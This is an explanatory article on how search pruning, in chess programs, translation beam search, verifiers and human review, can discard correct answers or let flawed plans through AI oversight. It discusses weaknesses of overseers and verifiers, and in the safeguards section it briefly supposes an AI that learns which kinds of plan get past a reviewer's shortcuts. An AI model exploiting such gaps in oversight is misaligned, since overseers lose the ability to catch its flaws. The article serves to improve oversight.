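# When early pruning of options hides the right answer from AI oversight

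## Pruning a search, and why overseers do it

Pruning means dropping some of the options in a search without examining everything that follows from them. Chess programs prune moves, and language-model systems prune lines of reasoning. The people and programs that check an AI's work also prune, because there are far more possible answers, objections and consequences than they could read. Most of what they drop is worthless, so pruning usually does no harm. It causes mistakes when an option that looked poor at first turns out to be right, or an objection that seemed too unlikely to follow up turns out to be decisive.

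Plaskett's puzzle, a chess problem that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970, is a clear example. White can force checkmate, but the winning line takes 29 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) and gives up a knight when White is already behind in material. When the grandmaster James Plaskett showed the position to players at a Brussels tournament in 1987, only Mikhail Tal solved it. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, ran two leading programs of the time on a corrected version. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, uses a neural network to steer its search towards promising moves. Of the 60 million positions it examined, 0.36% followed the winning first move, while about 92% followed a capture that the network had rated twice as likely to be best. Leela's final output put White nearly five pawns behind, with roughly a 6% chance of winning. Yet once the researchers supplied the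 first move, Leela found the mate within about 5.5 million positions, less than a tenth of the number it had examined before.

The other program, Stockfish 14, found the solution after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions. It was slow because it searches low-ranked moves less deeply, a handicap that fades as the search continues. Both programs are now old, and this is a single puzzle, famous for its difficulty. Maharaj and colleagues think Leela's guidance works well in most positions. Still, Leela could recognise the mate and had the resources to reach it, but an early estimate led it to spend them on other moves.

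### A small tree and a safe way to prune it

A search tree is the branching set of options, replies and further steps that a search could examine, and each point in it is a node. Suppose someone must choose option A, B or C, and an opponent then picks one of two replies. The numbers give the chooser's result, and higher is better.

| Option | Possible replies | Value after the opponent's best reply |
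|---|---|---|
| A | 6 or 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 or 4 | 4 |
| C | 9 or 1 | 1 |

The opponent takes the lowest number on offer, so the chooser should take the option whose lowest number is highest:

$$\max\{\min(6,5),\ \min(7,4),\ \min(9,1)\} = \max\{5,4,1\} = 5$$

This is the minimax value of the position, the result when both sides choose their best moves. By this measure, C is the worst choice even though it contains the best single outcome on the tree. In a deeper tree, the same rule is applied backwards from the end of each line to the present choice. The mathematician Claude Shannon applied it to chess programs at the very start of the field, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), using an example with three moves and three replies to each. When someone reviews a plan, the opponent's replies can stand for objections to it or for events that might happen once it is under way.

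Alpha-beta, the standard method for shortening a minimax search, skips branches only when it has proved that they can't affect the choice. Suppose the search has examined both replies under A and found that A is worth 5. It then turns to B and examines the reply worth 4 first. The opponent can always choose that reply, so B is worth at most 4. A is better whatever the other reply is worth, so the search skips it. Under C, the search can stop after the reply worth 1 for the same reason. It chooses A after examining four of the six outcomes, and a full search would make the same choice.

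This is exact pruning. How much work it avoids depends on the order in which the search examines the outcomes. If it had met 7 before 4 and 9 before 1, it would have looked at all six. A bad order makes the search slower but never changes the answer. However, this guarantee doesn't extend to the accuracy of the numbers at the ends of the tree. In chess these are nearly always estimates, and alpha-beta returns whatever answer follows from them, even if they are wrong.

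Forward pruning discards options without proving that they cannot affect the result. Smith and Nau, in *Toward an Analysis of Forward Pruning*, define it as deliberately ignoring nodes that the search procedure rates as unlikely to affect the minimax value. A forward pruner might discard C without looking at either reply, because options resembling C have usually turned out badly. Here that guess would be right, and it would take less work than alpha-beta, which had to look at one reply. But the same sort of guess could remove A, and nothing later in the search would reveal the loss. Shannon warned of this danger when he proposed the technique, writing that the screening should not eliminate moves that "merely look bad at first sight", since a move that leaves a piece open to capture is often strong.

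### The arithmetic that forces the guess

If every node offers $b$ options and the search looks $d$ steps ahead, there are $b^d$ lines to examine. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. Shannon estimated that one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and three moves by each side give about a billion. Evaluating a billion positions at one microsecond each, a speed Shannon thought very optimistic, would take more than 16 minutes for a single move. Searching to the end of a 40-move game would mean examining about $10^{120}$ lines.

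If alpha-beta always examines the strongest move first, it searches roughly $b^{d/2}$ lines instead of $b^d$. With 30 choices at each of four half-moves, a full search examines 810,000 lines, while alpha-beta at its best examines 1,799. It can therefore search twice as deep for the same work. Even so, a budget of a billion positions covers only about six half-moves exhaustively and about twelve with perfect ordering. A search that has to go deeper must guess which moves to leave out.

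Reviewers of AI work face the same exponential growth but can check far fewer options. Ten possible continuations at each of five steps make 100,000 lines, which would take nearly 1,700 hours to read at a minute each. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, ran into this problem while using language models on unpublished research problems in mathematics. One system kept launching sub-agents for hours until they killed the process by hand. They write that the number of possible next moves in a proof grows combinatorially, and they advise pruning throughout the exploration instead of trimming the result at the end.

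The largest efforts produce messages far faster than anyone could read them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) describes how a group of around 10,000 agents reached a proof in about 88 hours. Work on that problem alone took 2.7 million messages, which would take 7,500 hours to read at one every ten seconds. OpenAI also pruned whole problems. After its agents had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, it judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents there from the other prize problems. Within Navier–Stokes it was more careful, assigning separate groups to the versions that would yield a proof and those that would yield a disproof. A mechanical proof checker then verified the result, so nobody had to trust the messages, but few plans outside mathematics come with such a check.

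### Who does the discarding

An overseer is the person, model or fixed procedure that decides whether an AI's answer or plan is acceptable. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. One definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes from Amodei and colleagues (2016), is the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training AI models. The paper adds that no frontier lab has been documented using the field's protocols in production. People still do much of the overseeing. In a study of 86 deployed systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one company, about supervising coding agents. They concluded that developers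 choose efficient oversight over perfect oversight. One shortcut the developers took was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Anything the tests don't cover then goes unreviewed, usually without anyone having decided to skip it.

A verifier, a model or program that scores or checks an answer or a step towards one, often does the first round of discarding. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 problems that a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures listed as open. Checking every output by hand was infeasible, so the agent's built-in verifier narrowed the pool to 212 responses. Mathematicians, most of them working outside their own specialities, cut those to 27, favouring speed even though their judgements might be noisier, and specialists vetted what remained. Thirteen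 solutions answered the problem as intended. Of the 200 responses that the team could definitely mark right or wrong, 68.5% were fundamentally flawed, which gives a fair idea of how often the verifier passed a bad answer. The team did not grade the outputs on the other 488 problems, so there is no matching figure for how often it discarded a good one.

A process reward model (PRM) is a verifier trained to score each intermediate step of a chain of reasoning, which lets a system discard low-scoring lines of reasoning before they are finished. In beam search, for example, the system keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial lines at each step and permanently drops the others. Repeated sampling avoids this by finishing many independent answers before scoring any of them. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for PRMs comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and code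 generation, and open-ended work often lacks steps with a checkable answer. Armstrong and colleagues found that language models were better at auditing proofs than at producing them. When told to be ruthless, models caught bugs in arguments for problems they could not solve. The same models often accepted their own proofs too quickly.

Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them based on their arguments, without working through the task itself. In the small tree, the hope is that an opponent who wants to defeat B will point to the reply worth 4, so the judge doesn't have to search for it. The debaters prune options when they choose which points to raise, and in protocols that follow a single line of argument, more options are discarded at every turn.

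### Two harms and three causes

An overseer who prunes can reject a correct answer, as a player who trusted Leela's assessment of Plaskett's puzzle would have done. The overseer can also accept a dangerous plan without examining its flaw, such as option C when only its reply worth 9 is considered.

The small tree also shows why the second kind of error is harder to guard against. Alpha-beta rejected B and C after checking one reply to each, but it had to check both replies to A before it could rely on the 5. A reviewer can likewise reject a plan because of one sound objection, but must deal with every objection that could matter to approve it safely. A reviewer short of time skips objections, and each one skipped makes approval easier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects.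 They had run generic checks, but they needed evidence that would have exposed the particular fault.

Wrong rejections pose a different problem because they leave so little trace. If an overseer accepts a flawed plan, it may fail in public. A correct answer that the overseer discards stays among the other discards, as would any correct proof in the 488 ungraded Erdős outputs.

Either harm can come about in three ways. In a generation failure, the decisive line was never proposed. In a false prune, the line was available but the search dropped it. The dropped line may be a viable branch, meaning a partial line that could still lead to a correct answer, or a reply that would have changed the verdict. In a misjudgement, the search followed the decisive line to its end but evaluated it wrongly. For a dangerous plan, the decisive line might be an objection that nobody thought of, one that somebody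 dismissed as far-fetched, or one that somebody worked through and mistakenly found harmless.

The remedy depends on which failure occurred. More varied proposals help when the right option was never generated, a wider or longer search helps when it was pruned, and only a better judge helps when it was misjudged. One useful test is to give the system the missing line and see whether it evaluates the line correctly. Leela did, which suggests that the way it allocated its search had in effect pruned the move, though the program never formally deleted it. Generation failure hardly arises in chess because the rules supply a complete list of legal moves. A language model has to write its own options, so searching through them won't help if the right answer isn't among them.

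An early measurement of how the last two causes interact comes from machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) separated "search errors", where the program misses the translation its own model scores highest, from "model errors", where the highest-scoring translation is bad. They built an exact search that abandons a partial translation only once its score falls below that of a finished one. Adding words can only lower the score, so this pruning, like alpha-beta, never discards the highest-scoring option. On 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, ordinary beam search with ten partial translations missed the highest-scoring one 57.7% of the time. Exact search always found it, but quality fell from 30.3 to 2.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. For 51.8% of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation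 was empty. Pruning had been hiding the flaws in the model's scoring, so a more thorough search alone made the output far worse.

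## Pruning by fixed rules in chess programs

Programmers relied on forward pruning in early chess programs, largely gave it up in the 1970s, and brought it back around 1990 in a form that the strongest programs still use. Because they wrote it as fixed rules, anyone with the source code can switch off one rule at a time and measure what that rule loses and gains.

### Plausible moves

Shannon's 1950 paper described two strategies. A type A program examines every legal move to a fixed depth and then applies the minimax rule. A type B program examines only selected lines, but it follows each one until the position is quiet, so that it doesn't stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. Shannon expected type A to play slowly and badly, because it would spend as much time on pointless moves as on good ones. Strong human players seemed to work like type B. In an experiment by Adriaan de Groot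 that Shannon cited, a chess master choosing a move looked at 16 lines and only 44 positions.

A type B program has to decide which moves to follow. Shannon proposed giving high scores to checks, captures and attacks, medium scores to defensive moves and low scores to most others, then following only the moves that reach a threshold, which rises as the line gets longer. Forceful moves would qualify even if they looked bad, so the program would keep some sacrifices. It could still prune a quiet move several turns into a line, however strong the move was.

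Computers of the time were so slow that skipping some moves looked necessary. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*, a set of course notes, describes a Los Alamos program that took 12 minutes to search every move four half-moves ahead on a reduced six-by-six board. A program that considered only selected moves, running on a faster IBM machine, reached the same depth on a full board in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur.

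Programs using the two strategies played each other in 1966 and 1967, in what the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match* calls the first match between two computer programs. John McCarthy at Stanford had developed the selective program from earlier work by Alan Kotok. The type A program came from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. They played four games by correspondence over nine months, and the Moscow program won 3–1, according to the Computer History Museum's *John McCarthy, artificial intelligence pioneer, playing chess at Stanford's IBM 7090*.

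An essay quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki attributes the result to blunders by the American program, since the Moscow program was no better at positional play. Much better moves were available, so the essay concludes that the American program never considered them. The program may instead have examined them and misjudged them, but the essay's explanation fits what happened to other programs of the same kind. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2002) reports that programs that selected plausible moves had serious tactical weaknesses and frequently lost once type A programs could search five half-moves or more.

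### Searching every move

The best-known switch took place at Northwestern University, where David Slate and Larry Atkin developed a program called Chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, versions up to 3.6 used a plausible-move generator to select the "best-n" moves in a position. With this method, the program won all three of its games at the American computer championship in 1971 and again in 1972.

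In 1973 Slate and Atkin nevertheless wrote a new program, Chess 4.0, which searched every move. *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (2020) attributes this choice to the speed of the new computers, which a full-width search could exploit. *Chess 4.5* (1988), Slate and Atkin's account of a later version, also stresses the practical considerations behind the program's features. Chess 4.0 won the 1973 championship with three wins and a draw, and Type A programs soon dominated the field. They searched every move to a fixed depth, and most looked further along a few forcing lines, such as checks and recaptures.

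Smith and Nau (1994) wrote in *An Analysis of Forward Pruning* that chess programmers no longer used forward pruning widely because programs with it had done worse. They found this puzzling, since people seem to prune all the time and the best humans could still beat the best programs. Their description was already going out of date. By David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's count, forward-pruning programs won every World Computer-Chess Championship from 1992 up to the time of their paper. These programs had a better way of deciding what to prune.

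### Letting the opponent move twice

Null-move pruning tests a position with a small search instead of judging moves by their appearance. It assumes that having a turn in chess is almost always worth something. Suppose the search reaches a position with White to move and $d$ half-moves left to examine. It also has a threshold, $\beta$, the score at which alpha-beta can skip the rest of the position because Black has an option at least as good earlier in the line. The rule then works like this:

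1. White passes. This is illegal in a real game, and it gives Black two moves in a row.
2. The program searches the resulting position to a depth of $d - R - 1$ half-moves, where a normal search would go to $d - 1$. The reduction $R$ is usually 2 or 3.
3. If White still scores at least $\beta$, the program prunes the position without trying any of White's real moves. Otherwise it searches them in the normal way.

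If White still has a good position after giving Black a free move, White's best real move should do at least as well. Pruning on this assumption saves a great deal of work. On 138 tactical positions searched to ten half-moves, David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's test program examined 11.0 billion positions with a depth reduction of $R = 1$, 1.9 billion with $R = 2$ and 0.9 billion with $R = 3$.

The assumption fails in zugzwang, a position where every legal move does harm and the player would rather pass. Suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. The pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn. Whoever has to move must step away, and then loses the pawn and the game. If it is White's turn, White is lost, but the null-move test lets White pass, so Black has to move and loses the pawn. The search returns a good score for White, and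 the program can prune a lost position as though it were a winning one. Zugzwang is rare while many pieces remain but quite common in endings with only kings and pawns, so programs generally don't use the rule there.

The shallower search causes another kind of mistake, which can occur at any stage of the game. Suppose White can force checkmate in four moves, starting with a sacrifice that doesn't give check, and the program is searching eight half-moves ahead. After the sacrifice, seven half-moves remain. White needs three more moves with two Black replies between them, or five half-moves. The program tests what happens if Black passes, and searches $7 - R - 1$ half-moves further. That is five with $R = 1$, but only four with $R = 2$ and three with $R = 3$. Unless the free move lets White give mate sooner, the last two searches can stop short of it. The program then counts Black as ahead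 in material and abandons the sacrifice, even though the whole mate lies within the eight half-moves it set out to search.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu measured how often this happens. They searched 434 positions with a mate in four to a depth of eight half-moves, and 353 positions with a mate in five to a depth of ten. A search with only exact pruning should find all of these mates, so the misses are a fairly direct count of false prunes. With $R = 1$, the program missed 1 of the mates in four and 6 of the mates in five. With $R = 2$, the common setting at the time, it missed 49 (11%) and 61 (17%).

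### Checking before cutting

Their remedy, verified null-move pruning, uses $R = 3$. When the null-move test indicates a cut, the program reduces the remaining depth by one half-move and searches the real moves instead of cutting immediately. Inside that search it uses ordinary null-move pruning, which cuts at once, to limit the amount of searching. The program therefore cuts a line on null-move evidence only after two tests, one further along the line than the other, have both indicated a cut. If passing scored at least $\beta$ but no real move does, the program treats the position as zugzwang, restores the missing half-move and searches again.

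| Test positions and depth | Measure | Standard, R = 1 | Standard, R = 2 | Standard, R = 3 | Verified, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 tactical positions, 10 half-moves | Positions searched (billions) | 11.04 | 1.89 | 0.86 | 1.45 |
| 138 tactical positions, 10 half-moves | Solved | 71 | 66 | 65 | 71 |
| 999 winning sacrifices, 10 half-moves | Positions searched (billions) | – | 11.58 | 4.87 | 7.89 |
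| 999 winning sacrifices, 10 half-moves | Solved | – | 850 | 849 | 866 |
| 434 mates in four, 8 half-moves | Solved | 433 | 385 | 379 | 431 |
| 353 mates in five, 10 half-moves | Solved | 347 | 292 | 286 | 340 |

On the tactical positions, verification solved as many as standard pruning with $R = 1$ and did about an eighth of the searching. On the mates in four, it missed 3, while the standard rule with $R = 3$ missed 55. At eight half-moves on the sacrifices, it searched 16% more positions than standard pruning with $R = 2$, but its relative search size fell as the searches got deeper. On 869 middlegame positions at 11 half-moves, it searched less than half as many. Zugzwang can explain little of the improvement, because the researchers had removed positions in which either side had only a king and pawns. Most of it must come from threats that the shallow test had missed.

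In a 100-game match, the verified version scored 68.5 points against standard pruning with $R = 2$. This is a large margin, but the two versions differed in the reduction $R$ as well as in verification. No match compared verified and standard pruning at the same $R$, so the score doesn't show how much verification contributed.

Robert Hyatt, the author of the chess program Crafty, later tested verification by itself. Posting as bob, in *verified null move*, a discussion on the programmers' forum TalkChess, Hyatt reported playing about a million games without finding a setting that helped Crafty. The more he restricted the verification, the better the program did, and the best it could manage was to match the original. After running the test on other programs, he reported in the same *verified null move* discussion that verification was worth nothing or cost a couple of Elo points. (Elo is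 the standard rating scale for chess. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect about 64% of the points.)

These results are compatible because the 2002 test sets consist of positions where a striking move wins, and most positions in ordinary games aren't like that. A program that verifies its cuts does extra searching everywhere but benefits only occasionally. In *What is verification search & what is it for ?*, kbhearn similarly explains that verification helps with problem positions but adds little playing strength because zugzwang is so rare.

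### Searching later moves less deeply

Before a program searches the moves in a position, it sorts them. Crafty, for instance, starts with the best line from its previous search, then tries captures, then moves that have worked well elsewhere in the tree, and then the rest. If the sorting is good, the best move usually comes early, so a program using late move reductions searches the first few moves to full depth and the later ones less deeply. Stockfish has kept a table of reductions that depend on the remaining depth and the move's place in the order.

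If a late move scores better than the best move so far, the program searches it again at full depth. An early version of Stockfish also used null moves to decide when to search a move again. If passing went badly, the opponent probably had a threat. The program then checked whether the threat was connected to the opponent's previous move. If it was, and the program had searched that move at reduced depth, it searched the move again at full depth.

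Lim and Lee (2006), in *RankCut*, replaced the fixed cut-off with a measured probability. At each point in the list of moves, their method estimated how likely it was that any remaining move would beat the current best. They obtained these probabilities by having Crafty play 50 games against itself and counting how often a better move turned up later in similar circumstances. The circumstances included how far down the list the program was, how many times the best move had already changed and how the recent scores compared. When the probability fell below 0.75%, the program searched the remaining moves one half-move less deeply. If one of those moves turned out better, the program stopped reducing the rest automatically and went back to checking the probability at each move.

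Lim and Lee tested this on 2,180 tactical positions, using a version of Crafty that already had null-move and futility pruning. (Futility pruning skips moves near the end of a line when the side to move is too far behind for them to matter.) They report trees that were roughly 10% to 40% smaller:

| Depth in half-moves | Reduction in positions searched | Solved by original Crafty | Solved with RankCut |
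|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.5% | 1,678 | 1,675 |
| 10 | 28.3% | 1,777 | 1,771 |
| 12 | 38.7% | 1,848 | 1,832 |

The researchers point out that each loss is within one standard error. That test is too generous because it treats the two versions as if they had searched separate samples, when they searched the same positions to the same depth. The loss is small but grows as the search deepens, from 0.2% of the solved positions to 0.9%. RankCut probably does discard a few correct answers. The version with RankCut still won 40 games against the original, lost 10 and drew 74, because in a timed game it could use the time it saved to look further ahead.

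### What a deeper search is worth

A search that examines every move still misses everything beyond its last half-move. Suppose a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search can look 12 half-moves ahead when each position has 30 moves. If the program could narrow each position to ten moves, the same budget would take it 18 half-moves ahead. It would miss answers that depend on the other 20 moves, but it could find answers that first become visible between half-moves 13 and 18, which the full search would miss. Which loss is worse depends on how well the program selects moves, and chess programs have become very good at this.

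IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without using forward pruning. Its designers wanted "insurance" against simple errors and were not convinced by the research on null-move pruning. Their hardware could examine around 200 million positions a second. In three minutes it searched every move to an average depth of 12.2 half-moves and followed selected lines further.

In another TalkChess discussion, *Only alphabeta engine*, OttoLau (2025) asked how strong a program could become with safe pruning alone. A programmer posting as syzygy replied that he had removed the unsafe pruning from a version of Stockfish and called the result Cripplefish. It was 800 Elo weaker than the original, which corresponds to scoring about 1% against it, but it was stronger when both versions searched to the same depth. Another programmer recalled a similar trial with a different program,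 in which the version without unsafe pruning was perhaps 200 Elo stronger at depth 10, but two or three extra half-moves of depth were enough for the pruned version to win. Pruning made the search less accurate at a given depth, but the extra depth it allowed more than compensated.

The 800 figure dates from 2018. Blass (2025), in *Only alphabeta engine*, thinks the gap is clearly smaller now, because newer programs can often find good moves from their evaluation of the position with hardly any search. In November 2025 syzygy built an updated Cripplefish and reported that it nearly drew a game against Stockfish before losing in the endgame, but this was the only game reported and can't settle the question.

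Estimates of each rule's value vary a good deal. In the discussion that OttoLau started, Richard Delorme put the value of all unsafe pruning in a simple program called Dumb at about 450 Elo, with late move reductions accounting for 259 of that and null-move pruning for 92. *value of LMR and null-move* reports that Stockfish 1.8 lost only 44 Elo when Hyatt removed late move reductions, based on about 20,000 fast games for each version. One participant suggested that Stockfish's other pruning already covered many of the same moves, which would make late move reductions look less valuable than they were. The time limit also mattered. In the same discussion with Hyatt, Ed Schröder reported repeating the comparison in 15-minute games. The version with reductions won 37, drew 56 and lost 7, a gap of about 108 Elo, though from only 100 games.

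Stockfish's developers used to record estimates of this kind in its source code. Next Chess Move, a site that tests each new version, reproduces their notes. In *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018), the developers describe disabling each part of the search in turn and playing 60,000 fast games. *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020) gives about 50 Elo for futility pruning and 200 for a group of rules that prune at shallow depth, up from about 30 and 170 a year and a half earlier. The developers were still adding estimates in March 2023 (*Dev Builds » 20230325-0820*, 2023), but in August 2025 they removed a remaining set as "completely outdated" and "potentially misleading" (*Dev Builds » 20250809-0704*, 2025). The 2020 figures therefore describe one version under fast time controls, not the value of those rules today.

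Stockfish's developers still use pruning, however. In July 2026 they made null-move reductions larger in positions that already looked overwhelmingly favourable. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026) reports 22,383 wins and 22,000 losses for the change in a test of 85,504 games, a gain of less than 2 Elo. Such tuning can also go wrong when conditions change. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1730* (2025) says the developers removed some recently added reductions, which they had tuned on fast games, after the program lost strength in very long ones. Still, the overall record strongly favours pruning, since Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

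### What the safeguards have in common

The early plausible-move programs dropped a move because of how it looked, without gathering more evidence about it. Null-move pruning, late move reductions and RankCut all run a shallower search before deciding, which may show that the first impression was wrong. Lim and Lee attribute RankCut's tactical reliability partly to its reduced search, which still covers every move.

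A program using late move reductions repeats a shallow search at full depth when the result is surprising, and one using verified null-move pruning does so when it detects zugzwang. But if the point of a move lies beyond the reduced depth, the shallow search gives the program no reason to search again. Programs partly get around this by repeating the whole search to greater and greater depths, which makes the reduced searches deeper too. Stockfish eventually solved Plaskett's puzzle this way.

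Programmers also disable the rules where they expect them to fail. A program does not try a null move when its king is in check, or twice in a row. RankCut makes no reduction when Crafty has already marked a line for deeper search, or when it has fewer than 1,000 examples of the circumstances. Someone must identify a weakness before adding a restriction like these, and the restriction's value can be hard to detect in ordinary play. In *Interesting null-move test*, Hyatt allowed Crafty to use null moves even when the side to move had only a king and pawns, and its rating changed by no more than about 2 Elo. Another participant had expected a loss of 20 to 50 Elo and thought the test must be flawed.

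An opponent can exploit a weakness even if it does little harm on average. In the *verified null move* discussion, a developer who signs as Sam agreed with Hyatt that verification usually weakens a program slightly, but kept it because it prevents some obvious errors. Sam also argued that games between programs understate verification's value against people. Human players who know how computers play sometimes steer for locked pawn structures, where zugzwang can arise with many pieces still on the board. Similarly, a reviewer of AI plans who tests shortcuts only on ordinary plans could underestimate the harm those shortcuts do if the AI has learned which kinds of plan get through.

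## How a pruning mistake reaches the final decision

A false prune often does no harm. If a chess program wrongly drops a good move in a line that neither player would enter, it still picks the right move. Whether the mistake matters depends largely on whose move the search dropped and how far below the decision it was. Lim and Lee (2006), in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, worked out both effects mathematically and measured them on random game trees.

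### Dropping an option and dropping a reply

In the small tree used earlier to explain minimax, options A, B and C are worth 5, 4 and 1 once the opponent has picked the best reply. A search that drops one option or one reply can go wrong in four ways:

| What the search drops | Option it chooses | Score it gives that option | What the option is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | 5 | 5 |
| Option A | B | 4 | 4 |
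| The reply worth 5 under A | A | 6 | 5 |
| The reply worth 4 under B | B | 7 | 4 |
| The reply worth 1 under C | C | 9 | 1 |

Pruning option A lowers the chooser's result from 5 to 4, and the search predicts the 4 correctly. Pruning the reply worth 1 lowers the result from 5 to 1, because the search then wrongly scores C, the worst option, at 9 and picks it over A, which it still scores correctly at 5. Any other single prune changes neither the choice nor its score.

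Lim and Lee proved that this difference holds in trees of any depth. The chooser, Max, takes the highest value, and the opponent, Min, takes the lowest. Suppose a search prunes only Max's moves, at any level of the tree. Removing options can't raise the maximum, so each prune either lowers a score or leaves it unchanged. Taking maximums and minimums further up the tree can't turn a lowered score into a raised one, so every score that reaches the top is at or below the true value. By the same reasoning, if the search prunes only Min's replies, every score is at or above the true value.

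Their theorem about how moves at the top of the tree are ranked follows from this. If the search has pruned only Max's moves, no move scores above its true value. A truly worse move therefore can't overtake a correctly scored one, which keeps its true rank or rises. For example, if the search scores the best move incorrectly but the second-best correctly, it will choose one of those two. If the search has pruned only Min's replies, a correctly scored move can only keep its rank or fall. The search can then choose the worst move even though it scored the best one correctly, as it did with C.

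The result also affects how far we can trust the final score. If the search pruned only Max's moves, the chosen move is worth at least its score, but if it pruned only Min's replies, the move is worth at most its score and possibly far less.

To find out how much this affects the chosen move, Lim and Lee generated a million random trees for each setting. Every position had five moves, and each line ended in a random value between 0 and 1. The search dropped three of the five moves at random, either wherever Max was to move or wherever Min was. They then checked how a search without pruning would have ranked the chosen move. The chance of choosing the fourth- or fifth-best move fell sharply towards zero when the search dropped Max's moves, but tapered off only gradually when it dropped Min's replies.

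Real games are less random than this, because positions that share most of their history tend to be about equally good. Trees built with that property gave similar results, though the difference was slightly smaller. The difference also persisted when the search dropped three moves on one side and one on the other, which is closer to how programs work. In chess, a program that pruned its own moves harder seemed stronger than one that pruned both sides equally or pruned the opponent's moves harder, but the researchers called this a small preliminary study that needed a more detailed follow-up.

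### Mistakes far below the decision

Most mistakes deep in a tree don't change the value at the top. Suppose every position has five moves and Max moves first, so 25 positions lie two levels down. If one of them is scored too low, the result can change only if that position lies under Max's single best move, and only five do. If it is scored too high, the result can change only if that position was Min's single best reply to one of Max's moves, and there are at most five such replies. Either way, a mistake in a randomly chosen position has at most a 1 in 5 chance of changing the value at the top. With $b$ moves per position, the limit is $1/b$, and each further pair of levels divides it by $b$ again. A mistake six levels down in the five-move tree therefore has at most a 1 in 125 chance of changing the value at the top.

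However, with five moves per position, there are 15,625 positions six levels down. If each position has $b$ moves, going two levels deeper multiplies the number of positions by $b^2$ but divides each mistake's chance of getting through by only $b$. If the search makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere, the error rate at the top can therefore grow by a factor of up to $b$ for every two levels. Lim and Lee proved this limit by adapting a model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which every position is either won or lost. With five moves per position and mistakes in 0.1% of the bottom positions, the error rate at the top is at most 0.5% for a two-level search, 2.5% for four levels and 12.5% for six.

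Those figures are upper limits, and the researchers say that actual growth is usually much slower. With two moves per position and an evenly balanced game, for example, the error rate grows by a factor of at most about 1.54 for every two levels, compared with the theorem's limit of 2. Because it still grows, they advise pruning less towards the leaves (the positions where the search stops). To keep the risk at the top constant, the rate of mistakes has to shrink by some factor with each step down. In one simulation, the search pruned 10% of moves at the top and two percentage points fewer at each level below. Errors still built up, even though the pruning rate reached zero within about six levels. Multiplying the rate by a small enough factor at each level did prevent the buildup.

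A cautious scheme might prune too little to be useful, so the researchers also compared schemes on a fixed budget of 1,000 positions per search. They tuned each scheme to return the true value at least 75% of the time, then ran them all on the same million trees. The average search depth was 5.76 levels with pruning only at the top, 5.70 with pruning at a constant rate, and 5.67 with pruning only at the leaves. This order fits the theory, but the best and worst schemes differ by less than a tenth of a level. Depth varied more than that from tree to tree within each scheme, with a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25.

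If the search drops the best option at the very top, the decision always changes, because no level above can filter out the mistake. A single early prune is therefore no safer than a single late one. Pruning near the leaves is still riskier as a general policy, because the search prunes far more often there. An overseer who discards one of five proposals makes one judgement and can make it carefully, but a rule for skipping details deep inside every plan might run thousands of times without anyone checking the results.

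### What chess programmers found

Lim and Lee cite a chess result that agrees with their analysis. Heinz (1999) modified null-move pruning in the program DarkThought. Programs normally shortened the null-move search by the same amount everywhere. Heinz's adaptive version used a larger reduction where much of the search still lay ahead and a smaller one near the leaves. At depths of 8 to 12 half-moves, it searched 10% to 30% less on average than the standard method and kept the program's tactical strength. According to Lim and Lee, Heinz had expected the opposite arrangement to work best.

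The match is only partial, though. Dynamic pruning, as Heinz (1999) uses the term in *Related Work*, relies on a quick search of reduced depth, such as null-move pruning. Static pruning relies on features of the position itself. Heinz found that dynamic pruning should be more aggressive far from the leaves, which fits the theory, but that static pruning should be more aggressive close to them. Tabibi (2002), in *Re*, reproduces this conclusion from an earlier forum post.

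A likely reason for this contrast is that the two kinds of test are reliable at different depths. Near the leaves, a reduced search looks very few moves ahead, so it easily misses a threat. A static rule such as futility pruning works well there because a player who is far behind has little time to recover. Counting mistakes can't explain the contrast, because the number of positions grows in the same way under either rule. Lim and Lee held the rate of mistakes constant to isolate the effect of depth. In a real program that rate varies, and Heinz's results suggest that the variation can matter more than depth.

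### When the alternatives are alike

The harm from a false prune also depends on which moves remain. Smith and Nau studied this with two kinds of artificial game, both with three moves in every position. In one, each move adds or subtracts a point at random, and the final total determines the winner. Sequences that share most of their moves end with similar totals, so the choices in any one position tend to be about equally good. In the other, each final position is a win or a loss at random, independently of the rest, so knowing that one move is good doesn't help predict whether the alternatives are good.

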